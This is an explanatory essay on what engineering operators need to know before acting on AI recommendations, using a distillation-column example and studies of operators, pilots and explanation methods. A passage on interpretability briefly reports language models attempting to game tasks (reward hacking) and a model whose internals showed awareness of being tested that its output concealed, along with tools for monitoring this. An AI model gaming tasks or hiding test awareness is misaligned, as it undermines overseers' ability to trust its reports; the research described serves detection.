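# What Operators Need to Know Before Acting on an AI Recommendation in Engineering

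## What does an operator have to decide when an AI recommends an action?

An operator supervises a technical system and is responsible for the actions taken on it. The most familiar examples are control room operators in chemical plants and power stations, but the term also covers process engineers, air traffic controllers and grid dispatchers, who keep the flows on an electricity network within limits. Much of the moment-to-moment adjustment is automatic, while the operator monitors the system, sets targets and steps in when something drifts. AI systems now use the system's measurements to propose actions, which the operator may accept, change or refuse.

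In June 2026 the automation company Honeywell introduced Experion Cognition, a control room platform that recommends actions and makes some decisions itself, after a live proof of concept at a petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026), published in Hydrocarbon Processing, is the company's own account, and the efficiency gains it describes are potential. Honeywell expects the platform to widen each operator's responsibilities and to let less experienced staff run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. If that happens, more operators will have to judge AI recommendations without much experience of their own.

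### Advice, alarms, forecasts and automatic control

A recommendation differs from the other signals in a control room because it specifies an action and leaves a person to decide whether to take it. The alarm standard of ISA, a professional society for industrial automation, describes the main function of an alarm system as notifying operators of abnormal conditions or equipment malfunctions and supporting their response. *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (Siemens, 2021) quotes a definition of an alarm which adds that the condition must be one "requiring a timely response". The operator must work out what that response should be, often with a written procedure. A forecast projects present conditions into the future, also without specifying an action.

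Automatic control acts without a person's approval. Kravaris and Kookos, in *Understanding Process Dynamics and Control*, describe it as designing man-made systems to shape their response on purpose. A typical controller repeatedly measures a temperature, compares it with a target and moves a valve.

One product can both forecast and recommend. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes AI tools for air traffic control that predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, the path of each aircraft, and collisions. The same tools may also recommend new paths to avoid conflicts. Unlike a forecast, a recommended path can fail by resolving one conflict and creating another.

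### A distillation column

The following example is invented. A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. Steam heats the reboiler, a vessel at the bottom, which sends vapour up the column to meet liquid running down. Light components, which boil easily, collect at the top, and heavy ones leave at the bottom. The vapour at the top condenses. Part of the liquid leaves as product, and the rest, called reflux, flows back down and washes heavy components out of the rising vapour.

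The top product may contain at most 0.90% heavy components. An AI system forecasts that the figure will reach 1.00% and recommends cutting the reboiler steam from 10.0 to 9.5 tonnes an hour. Suppose the operator's screen shows only this.

The advice makes physical sense, because with less steam, less vapour rises and it carries fewer heavy components to the top. If the reflux flow stays constant, as the example assumes, the top product gets purer, but the column yields less of it. More of the light components then leave at the bottom, which makes the bottom product less pure. In some columns, though, an automatic controller, which the recommendation does not include, would cut the reflux along with the steam to hold the liquid level in the vessel that collects the condensed vapour. The same half-tonne cut in steam would then make both products less pure, because the split between top and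 bottom would stay the same while the washing weakened. Engineers separate the two effects by distinguishing external flows, which leave the column as products, from internal flows, which circulate inside it. *Dynamics and Control of Distillation Columns*, a 1997 tutorial by Skogestad, covers both.

The column also responds slowly because it holds a lot of liquid, all of which has to change composition before the products settle. This can take hours. Engineers summarise such a response by its time constant, τ, which is the time a simple process takes to complete about 63% of its response to a sudden change. After a time *t*, the process has completed a fraction 1 − e^(−t/τ) of its response. If τ is one hour, about 15% of the eventual change happens in the first ten minutes, which an operator could easily mistake for measurement noise.

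Slow response and linked variables are common well beyond distillation. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (Zech, Hammes and colleagues, 2026) draws on two projects in which AI adjusts heating, ventilation and lighting. A model sends a new temperature target, and the result depends on the building's thermal mass, air flow, sunshine, humidity and equipment capacity, none of which the model controls directly. Feedback comes late, through sensors that drift. Trying a recommendation is therefore a poor way to test it, because the system runs on the new setting for a good while before the effect is clear, and reversing the change also takes time.

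### The operator's options

An operator can do more than accept or refuse a recommendation. Gaube and colleagues list six options for air traffic controllers, as part of a general framework for human oversight that grew out of a 2025 research seminar. They define oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when its outputs or use create risk. The air traffic case is a filled-in template, not a study of controllers at work, so it describes what controllers may do but gives little information about how often they do it. The same options apply in a process plant with little change.

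| Option | Air traffic control, after Gaube and colleagues | The distillation column |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Use the recommendation as it stands | Cut steam to 9.5 tonnes an hour |
| Change | Adjust the parameters of the proposed solution | Cut steam to 9.8 and watch |
| Refuse | Override it and use one's own judgment | Leave steam at 10.0, or raise the reflux instead |
| Seek verification | Ask pilots, supervisors or ground staff | Send a sample of the top product to the laboratory |
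| Switch the function off | Disable it for some situations and work manually | Turn off advice for this column while its analyser is under repair |
| Escalate | Call technical support, or log the case for later evaluation | Call the process engineer |

A grid dispatcher has a similar set of choices. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) describes an arrangement in which the AI's advice comes with its predicted effect and a confidence level.

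Conditions in the column keep changing while the operator verifies a recommendation, so waiting can be risky. If the laboratory needs two hours to analyze a sample and the product will cross its limit in one, waiting for the result has the same effect as rejecting the recommendation. The operator may also lack the authority to choose some of the options. In the air traffic example, controllers can immediately override a recommendation in their own sector, but supervisors may be the ones who decide whether to switch a system on or off.

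Each decision to accept or override a recommendation is an act of oversight, which the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, which creates an illusion of control. They also distinguish the controller's work from slower kinds of oversight, in which safety engineers and developers go through logged computations to find out why a prediction failed, and compliance staff check the system against regulations. Those people can take days over a case, but the controller has to decide on a recommendation while the aircraft keep moving.

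### Two ways to be wrong

Overreliance (following wrong advice) and underreliance (refusing correct advice) can both cost the plant money. If the analyser on the top product has drifted and reads too high, the forecast of 1.00% is false, and an operator who cuts the steam in response sends saleable light components out with the bottom product, perhaps for hours. If the forecast is sound and the operator dismisses it, product that exceeds the 0.90% limit runs into the tank, and the plant has to distil it again or sell it for less.

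Whether it is worse to follow bad advice or to refuse good advice depends on the system. In air traffic control, the main risks are accidents and delays. Zech and colleagues report that in buildings, safety-critical failures are rare and the damage consists of wasted energy, discomfort and worn equipment, which restoring an earlier version of the software cannot undo. They add that the effects of a bad experience last after the problem has been corrected. Operators who no longer trust a system tend to disable it, and a disabled system is useless however well it scored in tests. Their evidence is experience from two projects, which they do not present as a formal study, but it suggests that following bad advice once can lead operators to refuse good advice for a long time.

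Operators also learn more about a forecast's accuracy when they refuse a recommendation than when they accept it. If the operator refuses the steam cut and the product stays below 0.90%, the forecast was wrong, provided nothing else changed. If the operator makes the cut, the same result alone doesn't show whether the cut prevented a breach or none would have occurred. An operator who nearly always accepts could therefore use an advisory system for years without discovering that it is mediocre.

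Operators therefore gain little from accepting every recommendation or distrusting every one. Gaube and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" for intervening when an AI's output is wrong and trusting the system when it works well. They treat this as more demanding than taking over after a failure or catching individual errors, because people and AI need it to do better together than either would alone. They also mention working conditions that can discourage it, such as productivity targets that reward quick acceptance.

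### What the operator must know before agreeing

To rely on advice selectively, an operator needs a view of the plant that does not come entirely from the advice. Human factors researchers call this situation awareness. Mica Endsley's standard definition from 1988, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) repeats, has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. For the column, perception means seeing the current composition, steam flow, reflux and feed. Comprehension means understanding why heavy components are rising, for instance because the feed has become heavier. Projection means anticipating when the product will cross its limit, with and without the steam cut.

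The National Academies cite a 2021 meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. That figure counts positive results across many fields and does not measure how much awareness helps with AI advice in particular. The finding does suggest a danger in the bare message on the column operator's screen. The forecast supplies part of the projection, but an operator who accepts it without the underlying perception and comprehension has no way to notice when it is wrong. The National Academies also apply situation awareness to the AI system itself, so the operator has to keep track of its status, confidence and data quality too.

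Before agreeing to the steam cut, the operator would want answers to questions like these:

- What is the top composition now, and does a recent laboratory sample agree with the analyser?
- Which measurements produced the forecast of 1.00%, and has one of them changed suddenly?
- When will the product cross 0.90% if nobody acts?
- How far will the cut bring the figure down, and how soon will the change show?
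- What will happen to the bottom product, which may have a limit of its own?
- Does the advice assume a constant feed and a constant reflux, and is either about to change?
- Did the developers test the model on feed like today's?
- How far off are such forecasts usually, given that this one exceeds the limit by only 0.10 percentage points?
- Would a smaller cut do, or more reflux, and how long would it take to reverse the action?

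Pilots were asking related questions decades ago. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of crews at two US airlines flying the Boeing 757, whose automation was then advanced. The pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about the automation's effect on workload, errors and their ability to manage the flight. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) later extended a list of pilots' questions from Wiener's work. The extended list includes what the automation is doing now, why it did something, what it will do next and how the crew got into the present mode.

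The questions arose from what Woods and Sarter call automation surprises, in which the flight system does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did. Crews generally noticed the misunderstanding when the aircraft flew past the point where it should have started down, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than from their displays. In some accidents that was too late. Surprises were most likely when the automation acted without an immediately preceding instruction, the pilots had gaps in their understanding of it, and the displays gave weak feedback about what it would do next. Late detection is a worse problem in a slow plant, because the column may take an hour to show what an aircraft shows in seconds.

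In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* (1990), Wiener expected that the cockpit findings would "probably apply equally" to nuclear power and manufacturing. AI advice has at least one advantage over an autopilot, because the operator can ask why before acting on a recommendation, whereas an autopilot has usually acted by the time the pilot asks. The instruction also comes from a different source. A Flight Safety Foundation briefing note says pilots should be able to answer, at any time, "What did I tell the aircraft to do?" The column operator has told the system nothing about steam, and so has to find out where the proposal came from.

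An explanation could answer the column operator's questions by giving the inputs that drove the advice, its predicted effects over time, the conditions it assumes, and the reasons for confidence in it. For the steam cut, these would be the measurements behind the 1.00%, how both products are expected to change after the cut, the feed and controller settings for which the advice holds, and the record of earlier forecasts on the same column.

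## Why is an account of the model's internals not enough?

People often call a neural network a black box because they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot easily follow what happens in between. The model's internals are the weights, internal signals and computations that turn inputs into an output. A mechanistic explanation is an account of which of these computations produced a given output. An operator deciding whether to act on a recommendation needs to know what the plant will do, and even a perfect explanation of the model can leave that uncertain.

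### The model, its inputs and the plant

When an AI recommends cutting the steam to a distillation column, an explanation could be about any of these:

- the computation inside the model that led from the measurements to the advice
- the relation between the model's inputs and its output, for instance how far the forecast would move if the analyser reading moved
- the column itself, including what is in it now and how it will respond to less steam

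Engineers can study how a model's output depends on its inputs without examining its internals, by varying the inputs and recording the output. Feature attribution describes this relation by scoring each input's contribution to one output. The scores describe the model rather than the column, which behaves the same way whether or not the model represents it well.

To give the mechanistic explanation every advantage, suppose that the model behind the 1.00% forecast is one line of arithmetic:

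forecast = analyser reading + 0.02 × rise in the feed's heavy components over the past hour

The analyser reads 0.86% and the heavy components in the feed have risen by 7 percentage points, so the forecast is 0.86 + 0.14 = 1.00%. This account of the computation is complete and true, and the operator can easily check it. It also shows how the output depends on the inputs. For example, any error in the analyser reading changes the forecast by the same amount.

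Now suppose the analyser has drifted and reads 0.12 points too high. The top product really contains 0.74% heavy components, and a correct reading would have given a forecast of 0.88%, which is within the limit. The steam cut is unnecessary, but the model's arithmetic is correct, so an operator could not find the fault by studying the formula. A laboratory sample would reveal it, and so might the temperatures near the top of the column, which vary with composition.

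The formula leaves out other facts the operator needs. The coefficient of 0.02 came from past data, and whether it still holds depends on the column's present condition. The formula also doesn't include the controller, which may cut the reflux along with the steam and make both products less pure. If a network of a million weights replaced the formula, the account of the computation would be much longer but would still lack these facts.

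### What an ideal reasoner would learn

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses decision theory to generalize this point. It starts with a decision problem, which has an unknown state of the world, *s* (whether the top product will exceed 0.90% if nobody acts), a set of actions, *a* (cut the steam or leave it), and a utility, *u*(*a*, *s*), which scores each action in each state. Before acting, the decision-maker sees a signal, *V*. In the column, the signal consists of the model's inputs, *X*, and its output, *Ŷ*, perhaps with an explanation, *Z*.

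An ideal reasoner knows how often each possible signal accompanies each state, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The average score of such a reasoner is

R(V) = E_v [ max_a E( u(a, s) | V = v ) ]

and nobody who sees only the same signal can do better on average.

Now add an explanation that software computes from the inputs and the output of a known model. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of the state is

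p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ) × p(z | x, ŷ, s) / p(z | x, ŷ)

The same inputs and output always yield the same explanation, whatever the true state of the column. Both of the terms for *z* on the right therefore equal 1, and they cancel. The ideal reasoner's probabilities stay where they were, so the best action stays the same too:

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

Guo and colleagues prove the result using a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell on comparing sources of information. Their definition of an explanation includes summaries of a model's internal computations, so the result still applies to a more detailed account of the internals.

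Suppose a breach of the column's limit costs €10,000 in extra distillation, and cutting the steam always prevents a breach but costs €3,000 in lost product, whether or not the cut was needed. The ideal reasoner should cut the steam whenever the probability of a breach is above 30%. After readings like today's, a breach has followed 60% of the time, so the cut is right. A full trace of the model's computation leaves the probability at 60%, because the trace would look the same if the analyser had drifted. The laboratory then reports that a sample taken when the analyser read 0.86% contained only 0.74%. If that lowers the probability of a breach to 5%, the expected cost of leaving the steam alone is €500, which is less than the cost of the cut, so the steam should be left alone.

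Guo and colleagues also conclude that an ideal reasoner who has all the model's inputs gains nothing from the model's output or from an explanation of it. Plants install AI systems because operators are not ideal reasoners, so the theorem cannot show that explanations are useless to operators. It does show that an explanation computed from the inputs and the model can't add evidence about the plant, so any benefit has to come from helping a person use evidence that already exists.

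### How an explanation can still help a person

An operator cannot take in every measurement at once. Guo and colleagues describe a decision-maker who in effect works from a blurred version of the inputs, and who may find the explanation easier to connect with the outcome than the raw data. On a column with two hundred instruments, a short list of the measurements that affected the forecast could help in this way. Everything on the list was already in the control system, but the operator might have needed twenty minutes to find it.

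An operator may have the right information but not reliably choose the best action. An explanation can help them estimate whether the AI is right, because they can compare the inputs it highlights with the ones they would expect to matter. For example, the forecast of 1.00% becomes more credible if it rests mostly on the feed and the operator knows that the feed tank has just changed. It becomes less credible if it rests on an analyser that a technician is recalibrating.

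In the second case, the operator combines the explanation with information missing from the model's inputs. Operators often have such information because they talk to technicians and the previous shift and can hear when a pump sounds wrong. To test for it, Guo and colleagues suggest recording the decisions people make without an explanation and checking whether an ideal reasoner would do better with those decisions and the model's inputs than with the inputs alone. If so, the people have relevant information that the inputs don't contain.

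A person who knows nothing about how the inputs or the AI's predictions relate to outcomes gains nothing from this kind of explanation, because they have no basis for judging it. Guo and colleagues conclude that the explanation must give that person direct information about the outcome, such as the probability that the AI is correct. This is a problem for plans to let less experienced staff run plants with AI advice, as Honeywell hopes to do, because a list of influential inputs is most useful to experienced operators, who could have managed without it.

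Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that explanations improve decisions only if they let people verify the advice. Guo and colleagues disagree, because information that doesn't verify the advice in the present case can still help people use their own knowledge better. For example, a notice that the column forecast was wrong in four of the last ten cases would not establish whether today's forecast is right, but it would be a good reason to call the laboratory. Guo and colleagues seem to be right, but the practical difference for an operator is small, because the notice is useful only if there is something else to check.

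*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) supports valuing information by what it reveals about the outcome and not only about the AI's prediction. Operators can use a record of how often the column's analyser has agreed with the laboratory to judge how well its readings reflect the product, whereas an attribution score only shows how much those readings influenced the prediction.

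### Fourteen operators and a forecasting transformer

Researchers showed 14 control room operators at Swedish industrial plants an AI forecast with an explanation. *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, and *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues, 2024) reports the interviews. Eight of the operators ran copper flotation, in which air bubbles lift copper minerals out of a slurry of ground ore. The other six worked in paper pulp production, where a digester cooks wood chips to dissolve lignin, the substance that binds the fibres together. A measurement called Kappa indicates how much lignin remains. Both processes respond slowly, and their variables affect one another.

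For each process, the researchers trained a Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network for forecasting, on the plant's historical data. It forecast the copper concentration or Kappa but did not propose actions, so the study covers only the forecasting part of a recommendation system. The network assigns weights to its input variables as it makes a forecast, and the dashboard showed operators those weights, which are a small part of the model's internals.

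The dashboard had four views:

- an overview that plotted the forecast together with sensor data
- a precision view that used quartiles to indicate how accurate earlier forecasts had been
- a feature-importance matrix with the weight of each sensor
- a detailed view, opened on demand, with the history of every sensor over a chosen period and the attention (another kind of weight) that the model gave to each moment

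The researchers first revealed the views one at a time and asked the operators to think aloud. Then they covered a new forecast with paper, left the explanations visible and asked each operator to predict the forecast. The operator pointed to a place on the paper and said how many units the forecast would rise or fall. Researchers call this task forward simulation. The idea is that people who understand why a model produces its outputs should be able to predict the next one.

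Only four operators, two from each process, used the explanations to predict the model's behavior, as the researchers intended. The others looked at the sensors they normally use and predicted where the process was heading instead. The figure of four out of 13 is approximate, because Brorsson and colleagues count seven pulp operators and six flotation operators in this task but state a sample of six and eight.

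Brorsson and colleagues give two reasons. Some operators did not understand the explanations well enough to use them, and the task closely resembled their daily work of judging where the process is going before they act. This resemblance also weakens the test, because when the model's forecast is accurate, an operator who predicts the process correctly will match the hidden forecast without understanding the model. The researchers therefore recommend including both correct and incorrect forecasts in future tests.

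The operators were sensible to forecast the process themselves, because their job is to run it and an independent forecast is a good way to notice when a model has gone wrong. But the dashboard made this hard. All eight flotation operators struggled to find the right information, and sensors they normally rely on were missing from the display. They also had to scroll between sensors and remember values, whereas their usual control system lets them plot several variables together.

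In the interviews, operators with less knowledge of AI commonly took an important input to be a cause of the forecast result. Some of them couldn't see why Kappa was important for forecasting Kappa. Its importance to the model is unsurprising, since the recent value of a slowly changing quantity is usually a good guide to its next value, but it makes no sense to someone looking for causes in the digester. The operators also did not understand why the flotation model used variables such as an encoded day of the month, which correspond to nothing they work with.

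The model could only forecast, but most participants also thought that it adjusted the important variables by itself to improve the results. A few believed it could act on the plant directly, by changing the chemical dose in flotation or the H-factor, a combined measure of cooking time and temperature, in the digester. Zhang and colleagues trace the mistake to the automatic controls already in these plants, some of which do calculate and apply doses. They warn that this misunderstanding could make operators passive, or afraid to give the system feedback in case doing so upset the process. Even an accurate explanation of the forecast's inputs would not correct an operator's mistaken belief about what the system is connected to.

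The precision view was not much more effective. Some operators read the quartiles as limits that copper recovery or Kappa should stay within. Even after the facilitators explained that the quartiles described past accuracy, participants generally did not use them to judge the forecast. This suggests that displaying a track record is not enough to make operators take it into account.

The importance matrix had one clear use, which was to lead operators to look at the highly weighted sensors first. Most did not understand the matrix initially, but this kind of guidance helps when time is short. Zhang and colleagues suggest that operators could judge a forecast better if the display showed the variables that operators themselves consider essential, even where these differ from the ones the model used. That is a good idea if the display presents those variables as evidence about the process,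 but presenting them as the model's reasons would gain operators' trust by misrepresenting how the model made its forecast.

None of the operators had seen the dashboard before. For safety reasons, they used it in a separate room without running the process, and they made no operating decisions that the researchers could score. So the study is better evidence that these misreadings happen than of how often they would happen after training. The misreadings came from the display and what operators already knew about their plants, so a more accurate forecasting model behind the same dashboard would probably not prevent them.

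### Who needs the internals

Some people do need to know how a model works inside, because they have to make a decision about the model itself. A developer decides whether to release it, an auditor whether to approve it, and an incident investigator whether it contributed to a failure. Each decision depends on an unknown fact about the model, and the model's internals can be direct evidence of that fact.

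In one example, Guo and colleagues trained two transformer models, one on toxic internet comments and the other on comments without toxicity. They then asked a judge, another language model standing in for a human auditor, which of the two had produced a given text. Their result about redundant explanations does not apply here, because the explanation depends on which model is running, and the text alone may not reveal that. They extracted internal features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into distinct patterns. The three most important features in principle held nearly all the information needed for the decision, but showing the judge one feature made no difference to its accuracy, and showing it five raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points. The gain for human auditors could be larger or smaller.

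Examining a model's internals can also expose shortcuts, in which the model gets good scores for a bad reason. A developer should question inputs like the encoded day of the month that puzzled the flotation operators. It might reflect a real monthly pattern in the ore or in maintenance, or a coincidence in the training data that won't hold next year. In language models, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies attempts to game a task.

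Most current research on internals concerns language models, and two leading groups have turned it towards practical uses. The interpretability team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used to concentrate on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift to work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now helps to monitor models for problems that their written output does not reveal, and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour, which has included cyber exploits against real systems. One reason for the shift is Lindsey's concern that reading models' outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models grow more capable, because they will do more of their processing internally without putting it into words. *A Pragmatic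 Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering by Google DeepMind's interpretability team a year earlier.

One of the newer tools translates internal activity into words. The outputs of earlier tools "don't speak for themselves", according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a short account of the new tool for general readers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe internal signals in text and another to reconstruct the signals from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the signals. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool helped reveal cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that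 it was being tested but its output did not mention this. However, training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful, and the researchers checked their audit findings by independent methods.

Some researchers are more hopeful about complete understanding. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the AI company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field wrongly concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of the neuron responses examined had one main job, and only 2–4% were not yet understood. An OpenAI project in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, though in an older model and with weaker tools. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for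 Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) find that individual neurons help an auditor discover hidden behaviours in retrained models. If these researchers are right, developers and auditors will benefit first, but knowing what every neuron does would not help an operator whose analyser is drifting.

Many industrial models are simple enough to read directly. Zhang and colleagues note that decision trees and linear models are interpretable by design, and the one-line column forecast is an example. A readable model lets an operator see which inputs it omits and how an error in an input would affect the result. If engineers build the model from material and energy balances, its terms also stand for real flows and temperatures, so reading it tells the operator about the plant. The operator still has to confirm that the instruments are right and that the equations fit the column's present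 condition.

A complex model's internals might also contain useful knowledge of the plant. For example, a network trained on years of column data might develop an internal signal that responds when the analyser and the top temperatures disagree. A tool that translated this signal into a plain warning would give the operator something to check within minutes. The disagreement would already be present in the measurements, but the warning would help an operator who can't watch them all. The operator would need some evidence of how often such warnings are right, but not the computation that produced them. For this particular fault, engineers could also program a direct comparison of the two instruments without examining the network's internals.

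## What do operators and engineers say they need to know?

Researchers often collect explanation needs as questions that users might ask about an AI system. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, drew up a bank of such questions that later work on industrial AI has used. They started from the explanation techniques available at the time and worked out which questions each could answer. Then they asked 20 designers of AI products at IBM what their users wanted to know. The bank has nine categories, which for the distillation column would give questions like these:

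- **Input:** What data did the developers train the model on?
- **Output:** What does the system produce, and how should I use it?
- **Performance:** How often is it wrong, and in what way?
- **How:** What is its general logic?
- **Why:** Why does it recommend less steam today?
- **Why not:** Why doesn't it recommend more reflux instead?
- **What if:** What would it recommend if the feed became lighter?
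- **How to be that:** What would have to change for it to withdraw the advice?
- **How to still be this:** How far could the readings move without changing the advice?

Most of these questions are about the model, but an operator who asks "what if I cut the steam by less?" usually wants to know how the column would respond. A tool that recomputes the advice for a different feed doesn't answer that.

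The designers mentioned 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the question bank. They often ranked "why" questions highest and performance questions lowest, and only three of the questions were what-if questions. Several dismissed confidence scores because users couldn't tell what to do with them. But the designers were speaking for their users, and few products offered what-if tools in 2020. One designer, who worked on a supply chain tool, said that users need to know what is causing a predicted delay in the supply chain because the cause determines what they do next. Nothing will help if the cause is the weather, but a phone call may fix a smaller problem.

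In a follow-up, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) turned the question bank into a procedure in which a design team collects users' questions before choosing an explanation technique. Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) then tried the bank on actual users in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*. They recorded 12 art historians thinking aloud while using an AI image search, and had to add 11 questions to the existing 49. The new questions included who is responsible for the system and whether it learns from the user's actions. Engineers and operators have since raised both subjects too.

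A fixed list of questions can miss things in industry too. In *How to explain it to data scientists?*, Degen, Min and Nagaraja (2025) studied an imagined Siemens system that would build and maintain machine learning models with little human help. They answered four standard questions about an output of the system: how the system reached it, why, how valid it is and how effective it will be in future. They drew the answers as diagrams of what an explanation should contain, which 12 Siemens data scientists criticised in interviews of one to two hours.

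The data scientists interviewed by Degen and colleagues asked for much that the diagrams lacked, including the conditions in which a model would run, the raw data and the cost of taking no action. This suggests that standard questions don't cover everything people need, although Degen and colleagues conclude that they do. The four questions seem to be a good way to start such interviews but a poor substitute for them.

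The team also recommends ordering explanations causally, from context to symptom, cause and remedy. One participant had proposed this order, and the team added a causal chain to the diagram for maintaining models. In a second round, the same 12 people chose which parts of the diagram they needed for each of five purposes, such as understanding the reason for an output or predicting how well a remedy would work. They chose the ranked list of remedies 41 times out of a possible 60 and the causal chain only 7 times, though a causal order may still make an explanation easier to follow.

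### Requests from plants and cockpits

*Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0* (Mević and Krivić, May 2026) reports interviews of about 15 minutes each with four engineers at the chipmaker Infineon. The interviews were about AI that predicts properties such as film thickness from machine data, so that the factory can physically measure fewer products. The engineers hardly used AI in their daily work, so they were mostly describing what they would want from it.

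They wanted defined limits or an external check to confirm that the system was working, and an alert when somebody needed to verify it again. When something went wrong, they wanted to know why and where to look for the error. They expected the system to recognise maintenance, process changes and new products. They also asked for confidence scores, an indication of whether the model had enough data, and a prediction of how changing a parameter would affect the product.

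One engineer would first run the AI in parallel with the existing procedures and compare the results. This works well for film thickness, because the factory can check the prediction by measuring the film. It works less well for recommendations, because operators who ignore the advice during the trial don't see what following it would have done.

Mević and Krivić point out that none of the four engineers asked for feature attribution scores, and conclude that current explanation methods don't match what practitioners need. The lack of requests is weak evidence against the scores, because the engineers did ask to see the input variables and may never have seen an attribution display. Operators at a German power plant who tried a dashboard rated feature importance as its most helpful part.

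Pulp mill operators were most interested in testing their own actions. *eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators* (Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a display, developed with the automation company ABB, for an AI forecast of Kappa, the measure of lignin left in the pulp. The researchers interviewed five operators, held design workshops with six and tested the result on three newcomers, 12 different people in all. The idea of an adjustable forecast graph came up in the first workshop. An operator could drag a planned adjustment or a disturbance, such as a change in the moisture of the wood chips, onto the graph and see how the forecast changed. One of the newcomers liked the idea because "today we guess a lot".

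The newcomers tried a mock-up made with design software, so their approval isn't evidence that the adjusted forecasts would be accurate. The forecast also extends only 90 minutes ahead, but adjustments to the digester typically take several hours to have an effect, so an operator might see little of the result the graph is meant to show.

*Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the EXPLAIN Project, summarises what 15 partners in Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands learned from eight industrial cases between 2022 and 2025. The partners studied people's tasks, turned their needs into questions as Liao and colleagues had done, and tested prototypes over three rounds. Operators who worked with forecasts found an overview of the sensors more useful than a list of available models. They reasoned about causes, but the explanation methods often gave correlations.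 Inspectors of electronic circuit boards needed to know which inspection criterion a product had failed, where the fault was visible, who had labelled the training data, and when the developers had last updated the model.

In aviation, practitioners are more concerned with whether advice suits the situation. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of UK air traffic controllers, found that their current tools are not always dependable, but the work is safe because controllers know where each tool fails and how to work around it. They learn this from using the tools and from colleagues. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes two experimental systems that propose clearances, which are a controller's instructions or permissions to an aircraft. Controllers have to judge whether each proposed clearance suits the current situation.

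Pilots gave a similar answer in *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a paper on AI support for choosing between airports. Some wondered why the system would recommend an airport or how it weighted its criteria, but their main question was how the information fitted what they intended to do.

### Sorting the requests

Most of these requests concern the inputs behind the advice, its effects, the conditions it assumes or the grounds for confidence in it.

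| Part of the explanation | What practitioners asked for |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Which variables the system uses and whether they are within limits (Infineon); an overview of the sensors (pulp mill) |
| Effects | How a parameter change would affect the product (Infineon); a forecast that responds to planned adjustments (pulp mill); the cost of not acting (Siemens) |
| Conditions | Whether the system has registered maintenance or a new product (Infineon); where a tool is dependable (UK controllers) |
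| Confidence | Confidence scores, enough data and a record of correct predictions (Infineon) |
| None of these | Who is accountable; how to correct the system; whether its aim matches the user's |

Information about inputs only partly meets the request to know where to look for errors. If the analyser strongly influences the column's forecast, an operator knows to check the analyser, but a list of influential inputs can't identify a blocked valve that no instrument measures.

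The Infineon engineers said that nobody can hold the AI itself responsible and that management should define who is. A clearer display would not settle who is responsible, although it could help that person afterwards. Zech and colleagues note that facility managers may have to explain failures to tenants or regulators, and for that they would need a record of what the system told them at the time.

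Operators also want to give the AI feedback. The pulp mill operators expected to tire of rating forecasts because, as one said, "you do not directly benefit from it". They preferred the adjustable graph, since adjusting it would both correct the AI and help them plan. They also wanted statistics showing whether their feedback had improved the system, but rejected competitive scores. Using the feedback is harder than collecting it. The EXPLAIN Project reports that retraining a complex model can take hours or days, and that operators with different experience may label similar situations differently.

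Electricity grids have the same gap. Viebahn et al. (2025) evaluated GridOptions, one of the first AI decision-support tools in a transmission control room. *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support* describes its use at the grid company TenneT as one-way assistance, in which the tool gives dispatchers context and recommendations but has no real exchange with them.

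The pilots' concern about intention shows that the four-part scheme leaves out the AI's objective. Suppose the column's AI is set to save steam, but today the operator needs to protect the purity of the bottom product. The system's information about inputs, effects, conditions and accuracy could all be correct, and the operator should still refuse the advice. Designers could address this by including the AI's objective among the conditions that the advice assumes. Five of the pilots also wanted to edit the criteria themselves.

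### Different jobs, different questions

| Role | Main questions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Control room operator | Where is the process heading, and what will my adjustment do? | 12 pulp mill operators; the EXPLAIN cases |
| Field technician | Which machine or part should I inspect? | Mostly indirect, from people who analyse faults |
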